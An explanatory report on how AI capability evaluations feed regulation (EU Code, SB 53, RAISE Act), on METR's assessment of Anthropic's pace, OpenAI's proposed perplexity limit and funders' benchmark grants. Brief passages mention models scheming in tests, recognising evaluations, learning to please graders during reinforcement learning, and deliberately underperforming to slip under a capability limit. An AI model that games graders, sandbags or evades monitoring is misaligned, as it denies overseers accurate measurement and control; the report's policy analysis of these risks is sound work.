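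In effect, the Code requires signatories to make a safety case. They define measurable levels of risk, based largely on what a model can do, and must include a safety margin that allows for poor elicitation, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must also send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

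Signatories also have to bring in qualified outside evaluators, with two exceptions. Under one of them, a developer may go ahead without evaluators if it searches early and can't find any, but it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty. A shortage of qualified evaluators therefore weakens the requirement, and funders can make this exception harder to use by training more evaluators.

The other exception is for a model that is at least as safe as an earlier one that has already been through the process. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also allow for measurement error and have no other reason to think the risk has risen. Even with these conditions, regulators have a reason to care about harder benchmarks, because a benchmark so easy that both models score 99% can't show that the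 new one is more capable.

The Code also limits how much outside testing helps capabilities. Signatories need outside evaluators' permission to train on their test runs of a released model. For tests before release, signatories need permission even to store or analyse the runs. This protects private tasks better than OpenAI's verbal promise about FrontierMath did, but developers can still use any method the evaluators publish.

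The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that the Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. The Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

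Martino Lena sees a gap in these powers because developers still decide for themselves what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public list of these choices so that the AI Office can compare companies. Methodology research could go further by working out which choices are defensible.

### What California and New York require

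*California SB 53* (2025) relies more on disclosure. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework describing how they set and assess capability thresholds, how they use outside evaluators, and how they take test results into account before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

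With each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, usually every three months. This partly addresses Barnes's worry about powerful models that companies use but haven't released. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

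SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard for tests or specify what result should stop a release. A developer must describe its approach to using outside evaluators but doesn't have to use them. Because a developer can't break commitments it hasn't made, it has some reason to keep its framework vague.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original text of the state's RAISE Act with one that copies much of SB 53, though the new text requires developers to describe their methods "in detail". The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended law allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and it creates an office that can add reporting requirements. That office could, for example, ask developers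 to report how they elicited a model's abilities, which SB 53 doesn't mention. Illinois has since passed a law on the same subject, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of tests | At least state of the art | Developer describes its own approach | Developer describes its own approach in detail |
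| Outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | Developer reports how far they were involved | Developer reports how far they were involved |
| Bar on release | If the developer judges the risk unacceptable | None beyond the developer's own framework | None beyond the developer's own framework |

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence when AI changes too fast for detailed rules. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and then checks what they say. Ziosi and colleagues also think California needs a stronger system of evaluation for this to work.

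California has started to build a system of independent checks on AI. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, describes a law that creates state-approved auditors whom developers may choose to hire, and a September 2026 order in which the governor asked for recommendations on mandatory independent checks. Moses also notes that California sets no standard that a model must meet before release.

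### Outside testers short of time

In 2026, some of the testers these laws depend on told Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks to examine a model before its release, well short of the 20 business days in the EU Code. Many had to share a single connection that limited how fast they could query the model. If such a limit cuts the number of attempts from 300 to 30 and every attempt fails, the testers can conclude only that the success rate is below about 10%, instead of 1%.

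Good cybersecurity tests are also becoming expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said the company had been asked to build a harder version of a popular benchmark from serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000 on the market where hackers sell them, so a test with 30 of them would cost $1.5 million to $3 million before anyone ran it. A developer that got hold of the tasks would also have excellent material for training a model to attack software.

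Chan blamed much of the strain on companies being able to choose whether to give testers access, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them. The EU's enforcement powers, which took effect soon after he said this, may help, but they don't give every outside tester a right of access.

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, thinks testing just before release comes too late, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal tests. The EU Code requires lighter tests at set points throughout a model's development, but it requires the full assessment only before the model goes on the market and after certain major changes.

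### Decisions that test results have changed

The clearest examples are the extra safeguards that several developers adopted in 2025. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter level of protection called ASL-3, because its tests could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for helping people make weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that the model had crossed it, but an inability argument no longer worked. If the tests had been easier for the model to fail, or the elicitation worse, Anthropic might have kept the weaker protections.

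Examples of delayed or cancelled releases are much harder to find. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, by a ControlAI adviser, says the adviser knew of no case where an outside evaluation had forced a delay or cancellation. Some important thresholds, such as Anthropic's for AI-accelerated research, don't depend on a particular test.

Tests may more often change smaller decisions that outsiders don't hear about. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives the example of a developer that strengthens its safeguards after evaluators show it a specific attack. The limits that Barnett and Thiergart describe matter less in this case, because a successful attack proves that the safeguard has a weakness, which the developer can then fix. The testing can't show that evaluators found every weakness, however. This kind of testing also adds little to what a model can do.

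Extra safeguards can help a lot if they work, but these cases are weaker evidence that measurement will make companies stop.

### False assurance and getting used to bad results

An argument that an AI system is unable to cause serious harm may be worse than no argument if it looks rigorous and persuades people to drop other precautions. Barnett and Thiergart therefore warn against treating tests as guarantees or relying on them as the main way to keep AI safe. In their view, people should act no later than when a test shows danger.

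Anton Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, worries about the opposite case, in which tests find something alarming and nothing happens. When he wrote, o1 was one of the newest models, and developers were publishing worrying test results about new models but releasing the models anyway. He thought this was teaching everyone to ignore such results. Evaluators should have been demanding that companies stop if the results showed serious danger, but he believed they showed only a worrying trend, and that dramatic publicity would therefore make the next warning less credible. He imagined opponents of regulation pointing out that evaluators had worried about o1 and that it had done no harm.

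Leicht also thought that many results were too ambiguous to serve as legal thresholds. When a model schemes in a test, worried readers see that it can scheme, while others point out that the testers prompted it to. Publicity makes this worse, because a frightening new ability attracts attention and makes the developer's product look powerful. A careful estimate of how often a model misbehaves gets far less attention, although Leicht thought it would be more useful for policy. If he is right, evaluators who depend on publicity will tend to produce the results that most help developers' marketing.

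Leicht complained that no government required models to pass particular tests, and this is still largely true. The EU Code does require signatories to hold back a model if they judge its risks unacceptable, and to explain how they reached their decision. That makes it harder to ignore a bad result without comment. But developers set the criteria, so a company could make the same decisions as before and write better justifications for them.

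AISI argues that independent evaluation gives decision-makers a fuller picture than developers' own tests and reduces conflicts of interest. AISI has a stake in this argument because it does such evaluations itself, but the independent FrontierMath scores for OpenAI's models show that the point is fair. Barnett and Thiergart think a worrying result can give people with different views something concrete to discuss and help build support for restrictions.

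The Trump administration's 2026 change of position on supervising AI releases counts somewhat against Leicht's prediction. Officials could evidently still react to warnings after years of alarming test results, though something other than those results may have prompted the change.

Leicht wanted each set of test results to lead to a recommendation, anywhere from "don't release this at all" to release without limits, and a statement of whether the concern was about the present model or later ones. He wasn't arguing for fewer tests. Someone other than the evaluators could make the recommendation. Adding these recommendations would take few resources and give developers no technical help, and people could check afterwards whether the warning had been right.

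## Measuring the pace of AI development in 2026

Safety cases and release rules mostly deal with one model at a time, but in the autumn of 2026 people began to argue about how quickly models were improving. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). A company that promises to slow down needs a way to show that it has. A single benchmark isn't enough, because models outgrow it within a few years.

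### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one score for each model. It uses item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. The online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain that the method puts models and benchmarks on the same scale, and that not every model has to take every benchmark. In a common form of the method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

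score = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), where x = a × (C − D)

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how steeply scores rise with capability. A program fits these values to all the known results. METR's time horizon uses almost the same curve, but METR bases difficulty on how long people take to do a task, while the index bases it on how well models do.

Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 140 and 160, and *a* is 0.2 for both.

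| Model's capability | Easier benchmark | Harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 140 | 50% | 2% |
| 150 | 88% | 12% |
| 160 | 98% | 50% |

Two models can still be compared when one has a score only on the easier benchmark and the other only on the harder one. But the easier benchmark measures the strongest model imprecisely. If faulty questions lower that model's score from 98% to 97%, its estimated capability falls by about 2 points. The same error near a score of 50% would change the estimate by only 0.2 points. Fixing a benchmark's faulty questions therefore improves the index most when models score close to 100%.

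Epoch AI's scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and Gemini 3 Pro had the top score at the end of 2025, about 154. Epoch found that the best score had grown almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before, and dated the acceleration to April 2024.

Anthropic adapted Epoch's published method. According to the online notes *Epoch AI*, its version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have results on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the notes warn against comparing Anthropic's scores directly with Epoch's. The two are still close for some older models. For example, o1 scores 142.5 on Anthropic's version and 142.3 on Epoch's.

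Anthropic has adopted a nonprofit's index for evaluating AI models. The documented use is in its risk evaluations, starting with Claude Mythos Preview, but its engineers could also use the index to track their own progress.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and looked at benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no payment. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

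Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR had better access than it expected, although Anthropic could turn down particular requests. METR relied on records and interviews. It did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, and did not get to.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times the earlier pace would not have surprised them. They based this estimate on Anthropic's index, which produces a range of estimates, and on evidence that isn't public.

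| How METR measured the change in pace | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same models | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row comes from changing assumptions, such as the distribution of task difficulty, and Brinsa reports that most alternatives fit the data about equally well. A reader who saw only the first row would therefore be too confident. Nguyen and Fithian earlier raised a similar problem with the time horizon, where a tenfold increase can be easy or hard depending on where it starts.

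According to Bot Mutiny, METR offered two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The acceleration that Epoch dates to April 2024 came almost at the start of METR's comparison period, so METR was comparing 2026 with a period when the industry was already progressing quickly, which would make any speedup in 2026 look smaller.

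Internal data made an important difference to the result. METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones by dating each from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), explains that the released models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. The unreleased models made a lasting change in pace look more likely. This justified Barnes's worry that tests of released models reveal too little about the models companies have internally.

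### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. If that guess is right, AI would account for about 0.8 of a rise in Anthropic's pace from 1 to 2, and without it Anthropic would still be going about 1.2 times as fast as before.

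The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. Brinsa points out that an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping. A twelvefold gain in how fast staff work is therefore compatible with a twofold gain in the models.

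AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs of such contributions. METR saw no bottleneck that would obviously stop the pace from rising further in the next year.

Informed people changed their minds because of these findings. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz, who thought the result should have surprised nobody. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) said he now thought it much more likely that AI would soon automate AI research. His view on whether progress would then keep accelerating changed less, since a shortage of compute for experiments might still hold it back. Part of his reasoning relies on METR's statement that it saw no foreseeable bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of this question,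 so neither Davidson nor his readers can check it.

### A threshold at about a factor of two

METR also disagreed with Anthropic about what Anthropic's risk report should have said. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, but put the speedup below a factor of 2. In the private version, which was less definite, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa quotes it.

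METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 for one leading indicator from the private figures. It thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing this as about two rather than less than two. That seems right, because 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, and the interval in METR's own main analysis ran from 1.5 to 2.8. No method available in 2026 could have shown whether Anthropic's speed-up was above or below two.

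METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not present this as its position, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed by the time of the November assessment.

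In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February report and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and the report's counting of missing answers as "no". It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still accepted that the risk was very low, but it based this judgement on other evidence, including its own tests.

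METR recommended at the time that Anthropic report more leading indicators of progress, and by August the private report contained at least one, though METR's advice may not have been the reason. This kind of work advances safety unusually well relative to capabilities, because a better staff survey or an honest statement about the figure of 1.97 doesn't make a model more capable.

### What Anthropic redacted

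Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the report's findings depended on the missing information. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help its competitors move faster.

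Bot Mutiny lists some of what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These could help a rival. Suppose a developer is considering ten changes to its training method and can test only one each month. If it learns that a competitor got most of its recent gains from one of them, it can start there and may save several months, even without the competitor's code, tasks or model weights.

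This complicates the view that results are much safer to share than tasks. That view holds fairly well for results about what a finished model can do, but less well for measurements of how a company makes progress, because other developers can learn from them which research is productive. Christiano's point that developers already have a feel for what models can do doesn't apply to a competitor's unreleased training methods.

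Readers have reason to discount Anthropic's explanation, because it was about to sell shares and a company can usually find a commercial reason to keep its internal figures private. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

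METR also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which is a real weakness in the arrangement. Still, its report shows that evaluators can collect sensitive evidence and publish a conclusion while keeping the details from competitors. This keeps *C* low and preserves much of *S*, provided people trust the evaluator. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence, which would let legislators check METR's judgment without publishing everything. The evaluator would hold material that a rival or a foreign government might want to steal, so money for its security would count as safety spending too.

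### Loss and perplexity

Seventeen days after METR's report, OpenAI published a different measure of pace, which concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A program splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next.

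Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token passage probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.2. Its loss is

(0.105 + 0.693 + 1.386 + 1.609) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.95

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and here it is about 2.6. A model with that perplexity is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.6 equally likely tokens. Loss is also called log-perplexity, and lower values of both loss and perplexity are better. Loss also measures compression, because a program that predicts a text well can store it in less space.

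Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most AI techniques just harness an intelligence that comes from training a good compressor. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that how well models compress text is the most important thing to track. As a first step, he published the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase that the models had not trained on.

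Within two days, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures and found an acceleration that outsiders had not been able to measure before. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they were almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came almost entirely from later stages of training, except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

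Part of the pattern could come from how it was measured. The philosopher Toby Ord was concerned that the shape of the graph was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubted that the acceleration was an artefact but did not rule it out. OpenAI admits that its held-out set is small. Some readers also worried that the figures did not correct for a change in how OpenAI split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but that change came two years before the bend in the line, so it can't easily explain the bend.

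### A shared limit on loss

Pachocki wanted developers to use such figures to limit themselves. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the main passage. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks nobody may be testing for them yet. He also expects models to recognise tests more often and current auditing methods to work less well.

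He therefore proposed that developers agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and commit not to cross it until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. This would require passing a concrete milestone, such as developing a replacement for the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. Developers would then agree on further limits.

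If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a loss of 0.68 to 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2. GPT-4o's loss was about 0.904. Getting from there to 0.69 would take nearly ten years at the old rate and about 16 months at the new one.

Loss has some advantages for this purpose. A developer can measure it without writing tasks, building a grader or finding the right prompt, and before anyone knows which dangerous skills to test for. Loss also can't saturate the way SWE-bench Verified did, or at least not for a long time. Cotra called it a natural thing to track and to base limits on.

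But Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which changes the average loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their average losses are 0.90 and 0.69. The second model appears to have entered Pachocki's range, though it is no better than the first. Several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this was not hard. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters, for instance, would give both models the same figure.

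Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the same post, objected that a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cared about. He also pointed out that developers under the limit would keep discovering better training methods, which could all be used as soon as the limit rose or someone stole them. He preferred caps on computing power. Davidmanheim thought perplexity was harder to game than most alternatives, unless a company deliberately sabotaged its result on a particular data set, but agreed that a limit on pretraining alone was not enough.

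### Kaplan's three objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train it on graded tasks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports the figures Kaplan used to show this.

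| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. That is a large gap, since the industry took 21 months to gain about 16.5 points on Epoch's version of the index, from the first GPT-4 to o1. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

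A limit on loss could therefore block a less capable model and allow a more capable one. For example, an agreement among developers not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on Anthropic's capability index.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can change its model's loss by reorganising training or changing the evaluation's format. For example, it might hold some code back from pretraining and teach it to the model later. The model's pretraining loss on code would look worse, but the finished model might be just as good.

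The third objection is the most relevant to whether measurement helps safety. If a limit covers only pretraining, developers will put more effort into reinforcement learning, and Kaplan thinks that could be more dangerous. Experiments on o3 by Apollo Research and OpenAI provide independent evidence for his concern, since later versions from a reinforcement learning run were much more likely to follow what they believed a grader wanted. A company can also make this substitution in practice. By OpenAI's own figures, its models improved enormously between 2023 and late 2025 with very little change in loss.

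Even a perfectly accurate measure of pretraining could make AI less safe if developers used it as their only limit. Pachocki also asked for "other measurements", and adding a limit on reinforcement learning would address much of this problem. But he didn't say what that limit should be, and Kaplan's figures suggest that it would have to restrain AI development at least as much as the limit on pretraining.

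Kaplan would rather measure models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. oaoage reports that Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and other developers. Before Kaplan replied, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic said it preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative.

Those measures also have problems. If Anthropic had promised to go no faster than 1.5 times its earlier pace, METR's analyses, which range from 1.1 to 2.9, could not have shown whether it had kept the promise. A limit on capability would also change companies' incentives. Companies that compete on a benchmark work hard on prompts and tools to raise their scores, but a company under a limit would benefit from testing its model badly or from a model that deliberately did worse. Regulators would then need ways to detect scores that understate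 a model's ability. Developers usually know more than outsiders about how to get the best performance from their own models, so research on detecting hidden ability should help regulators more than developers.

### What publication cost and what the public gained

Both companies gave up something by publishing. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's figures showed competitors more clearly where it stood, but that he thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this.

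| Publication | What competitors could learn | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic, 5 November | The approximate pace, with most of the explanation redacted | Anthropic's pace had probably doubled, mostly because of AI |
| OpenAI's loss figures, 22 November | OpenAI's position, and that pretraining was paying off again | Loss was falling about seven times as fast as before |
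| Anthropic's loss curve, 4 December | How quickly Anthropic's pretraining was improving | A second company's trend, and evidence of what loss leaves out |

The figures could harm OpenAI without harming safety. If a competitor uses them to win customers, OpenAI loses money, but AI as a whole may develop no faster. The figures could speed up the field if a developer that had given up on pretraining invested in it again after seeing OpenAI's curve. The largest companies have their own curves and probably didn't need OpenAI's, so smaller or less advanced developers had the most to learn.

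The harm to Anthropic from METR's assessment was more reputational. The public learned that the company had roughly doubled its pace while its chief executive was asking everyone to slow down, and that its August report had understated what the private version said. Investors may well have liked the first finding. Because of the redactions, competitors got little technical help, but outsiders also could not fit their own trend to METR's evidence and ask for the data that would settle the remaining doubts, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham did with OpenAI's figures.

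For the public, OpenAI's 13 numbers were easier to use, but METR's assessment answered the more important question of how much of the progress came from AI itself. Loss can't show that, and METR could investigate it only by talking to staff and seeing internal records. The two companies' loss curves also aren't directly comparable, because each company measures its models on its own code, so readers can compare only how the slopes change.

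A company's judgment of what is too sensitive to publish may also depend on what its competitors have published. Nathan Calvin strongly suspected that METR's unredacted report contained Anthropic's loss figures, though he said he had no private information. If he was right, Anthropic withheld the figures on 5 November and released at least some of them a month later, after OpenAI had published its own. A funder or government that persuades one company to disclose data may therefore get data from other companies too.

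*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published after Amodei's essay, gives figures for how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. These may be the figures least useful to a competitor, who could not learn from them how to train a better model. Anthropic said it planned to have evaluators from several organisations verify such numbers, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

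## How safety funders have chosen and how they could choose

In the summer of 2023, while Christiano was arguing that evaluators should publish more, Ajeya Cotra was preparing to fund more evaluations. She worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker funded mostly by the foundation Good Ventures. She wanted to invite researchers to build tests of language-model agents like those of ARC Evals. She expected this "to shorten timelines to superhuman AI", which she considered harmful in itself. But she thought the tests would do more good than harm, by convincing people that powerful AI was close (if it was) and by letting companies and governments tie precautions to what models could do.

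### A survey before the grants

Cotra was worried about the unilateralist's curse. If any one of several funders can pay for a risky project, the project goes ahead when the most optimistic funder approves, even if the rest think it harmful. Suppose ten funders independently consider a project that would do slight harm, and each has a one in five chance of mistakenly judging it good. The chance that at least one of them pays for it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

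So she asked other people first, and published their answers in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study* (an RFP is a request for proposals). She wrote to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time on reducing catastrophic risks from AI for several years, and 30 replied. Those who let her name them include Christiano, Bostrom and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. She asked whether the programme would be good or bad, leaving aside other uses for the money.

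| Overall view | Replies |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Leaning positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Leaning negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

First instincts were less favourable. Sixteen people liked the idea at once, and 11 felt torn.

Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, only 18 of the 47 people surveyed would have been opponents. That is decent evidence that most of the people Cotra chose would not have stopped her. But one reader objected that someone independent should have run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over funding in the field, her email began by saying what she wanted to launch, and the answers were not anonymous, so anyone who hoped for a grant had a reason to be encouraging. She had tried to include academics, company staff, policy experts and known pessimists, which helps with the bias in whom she chose but doesn't remove the pressure to be encouraging.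 A third party could have collected the answers and passed on only the totals.

The written answers are more useful than the totals. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no idea whether the programme would be good. He thought evaluations might well give false security or miss the real problems, and that even good ones might not lead to anything, because nobody had a workable plan for responding to dangerous capabilities. He would have preferred work on hard limits to capabilities. He thought evaluations could help people set and enforce such limits, but did not expect them to be used that way. Three years later OpenAI proposed a limit of roughly that kind, though it does not yet bind any developer.

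Oliver Habryka leaned positive, depending on the size of the training runs the programme funded. He thought it would be bad to fund a $5 million run on a large variety of game environments, but runs costing less than about $1 million were probably fine. Jonathan Uesato was positive overall, and even more confident about tests of specifically dangerous capabilities, since they are less closely tied to general progress.

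Daniel Kokotajlo was as confident that the programme was good as he ever was about anything in AI strategy, but he thought there was about a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time. In the terms used earlier, Cotra's respondents judged whether *S* − *C* was above zero, and she had told them to leave out *A*.

### What the first call paid for

Open Philanthropy opened its call for agent benchmarks in November 2023, offering grants of $300,000 to $3 million. It wanted realistic tasks, the hardest of which would take an expert at least a few hours, and scores that would rise gradually. The benchmarks were meant to settle an argument by making sceptics more worried if agents did well and worried experts less worried, for the time being, if agents did badly. On the call's page, Open Philanthropy acknowledges the argument that such benchmarks could speed up dangerous AI and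 links to Cotra's survey.

Projects to design better agents were not eligible, but a benchmark needs an agent to test. In a webinar for applicants, Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy said he expected grantees to put some effort into building an agent but most of their effort into measurement. He also wrote in his slides, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, that grantees could reduce the risk in some cases by not releasing a benchmark.

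The call closed in July 2024 after $25 million in grants. A companion call, for forecasts and other studies of AI's effects, closed after $2 million, according to Open Philanthropy. At least $6.7 million went to tests of hacking ability. The largest of these grants, described in Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark*, gave $2.9 million to a project led by Percy Liang. Other grants funded tests of more general abilities. Good Ventures' *Center for Open Science — LLM Research Benchmark* records $1.7 million for a test of how well models evaluate, replicate and conduct scientific research, and Open Philanthropy's *Princeton University AI R&D Benchmark* records $863,143 for a test of how well they conduct AI research.

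Some of the benchmarks reached the people Cotra had in mind. Open Philanthropy reported in February 2025 that the British and American governments' AI safety institutes had used two of them, Cybench for hacking and LAB-Bench for laboratory biology, to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Both models came out, and there is no public sign that either benchmark changed the terms of release. The benchmarks also aged quickly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already matched or beat human experts in two of the five LAB-Bench categories that Open Philanthropy counted.

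### Money that reached agent builders

In 2024 a forum user pointed out that two of the grants had gone to professors who build agents. One was about $1 million to Princeton for a software benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, a co-creator of SWE-bench. The other, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Carnegie Mellon University Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks*, was $547,452 for a project led by Graham Neubig, who had co-founded a company that makes an open-source coding agent. One person replied that a funder can reasonably pay someone for helpful work even if they also do harmful work, especially for benchmarks, because their quality is easy to judge. This person also suspected that most such benchmarks turn out rather underwhelming.

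The Carnegie Mellon work became *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a simulated software company where an agent manages projects, shares files and messages colleagues played by language models. Each task comes with a script that gives partial credit at checkpoints. This is a good design for a test, and very close to what developers buy for training. Another team built a new benchmark, *TheMCPCompany* (2025), on top of it, partly because the four office programs in *TheAgentCompany* give an agent so many possible actions.

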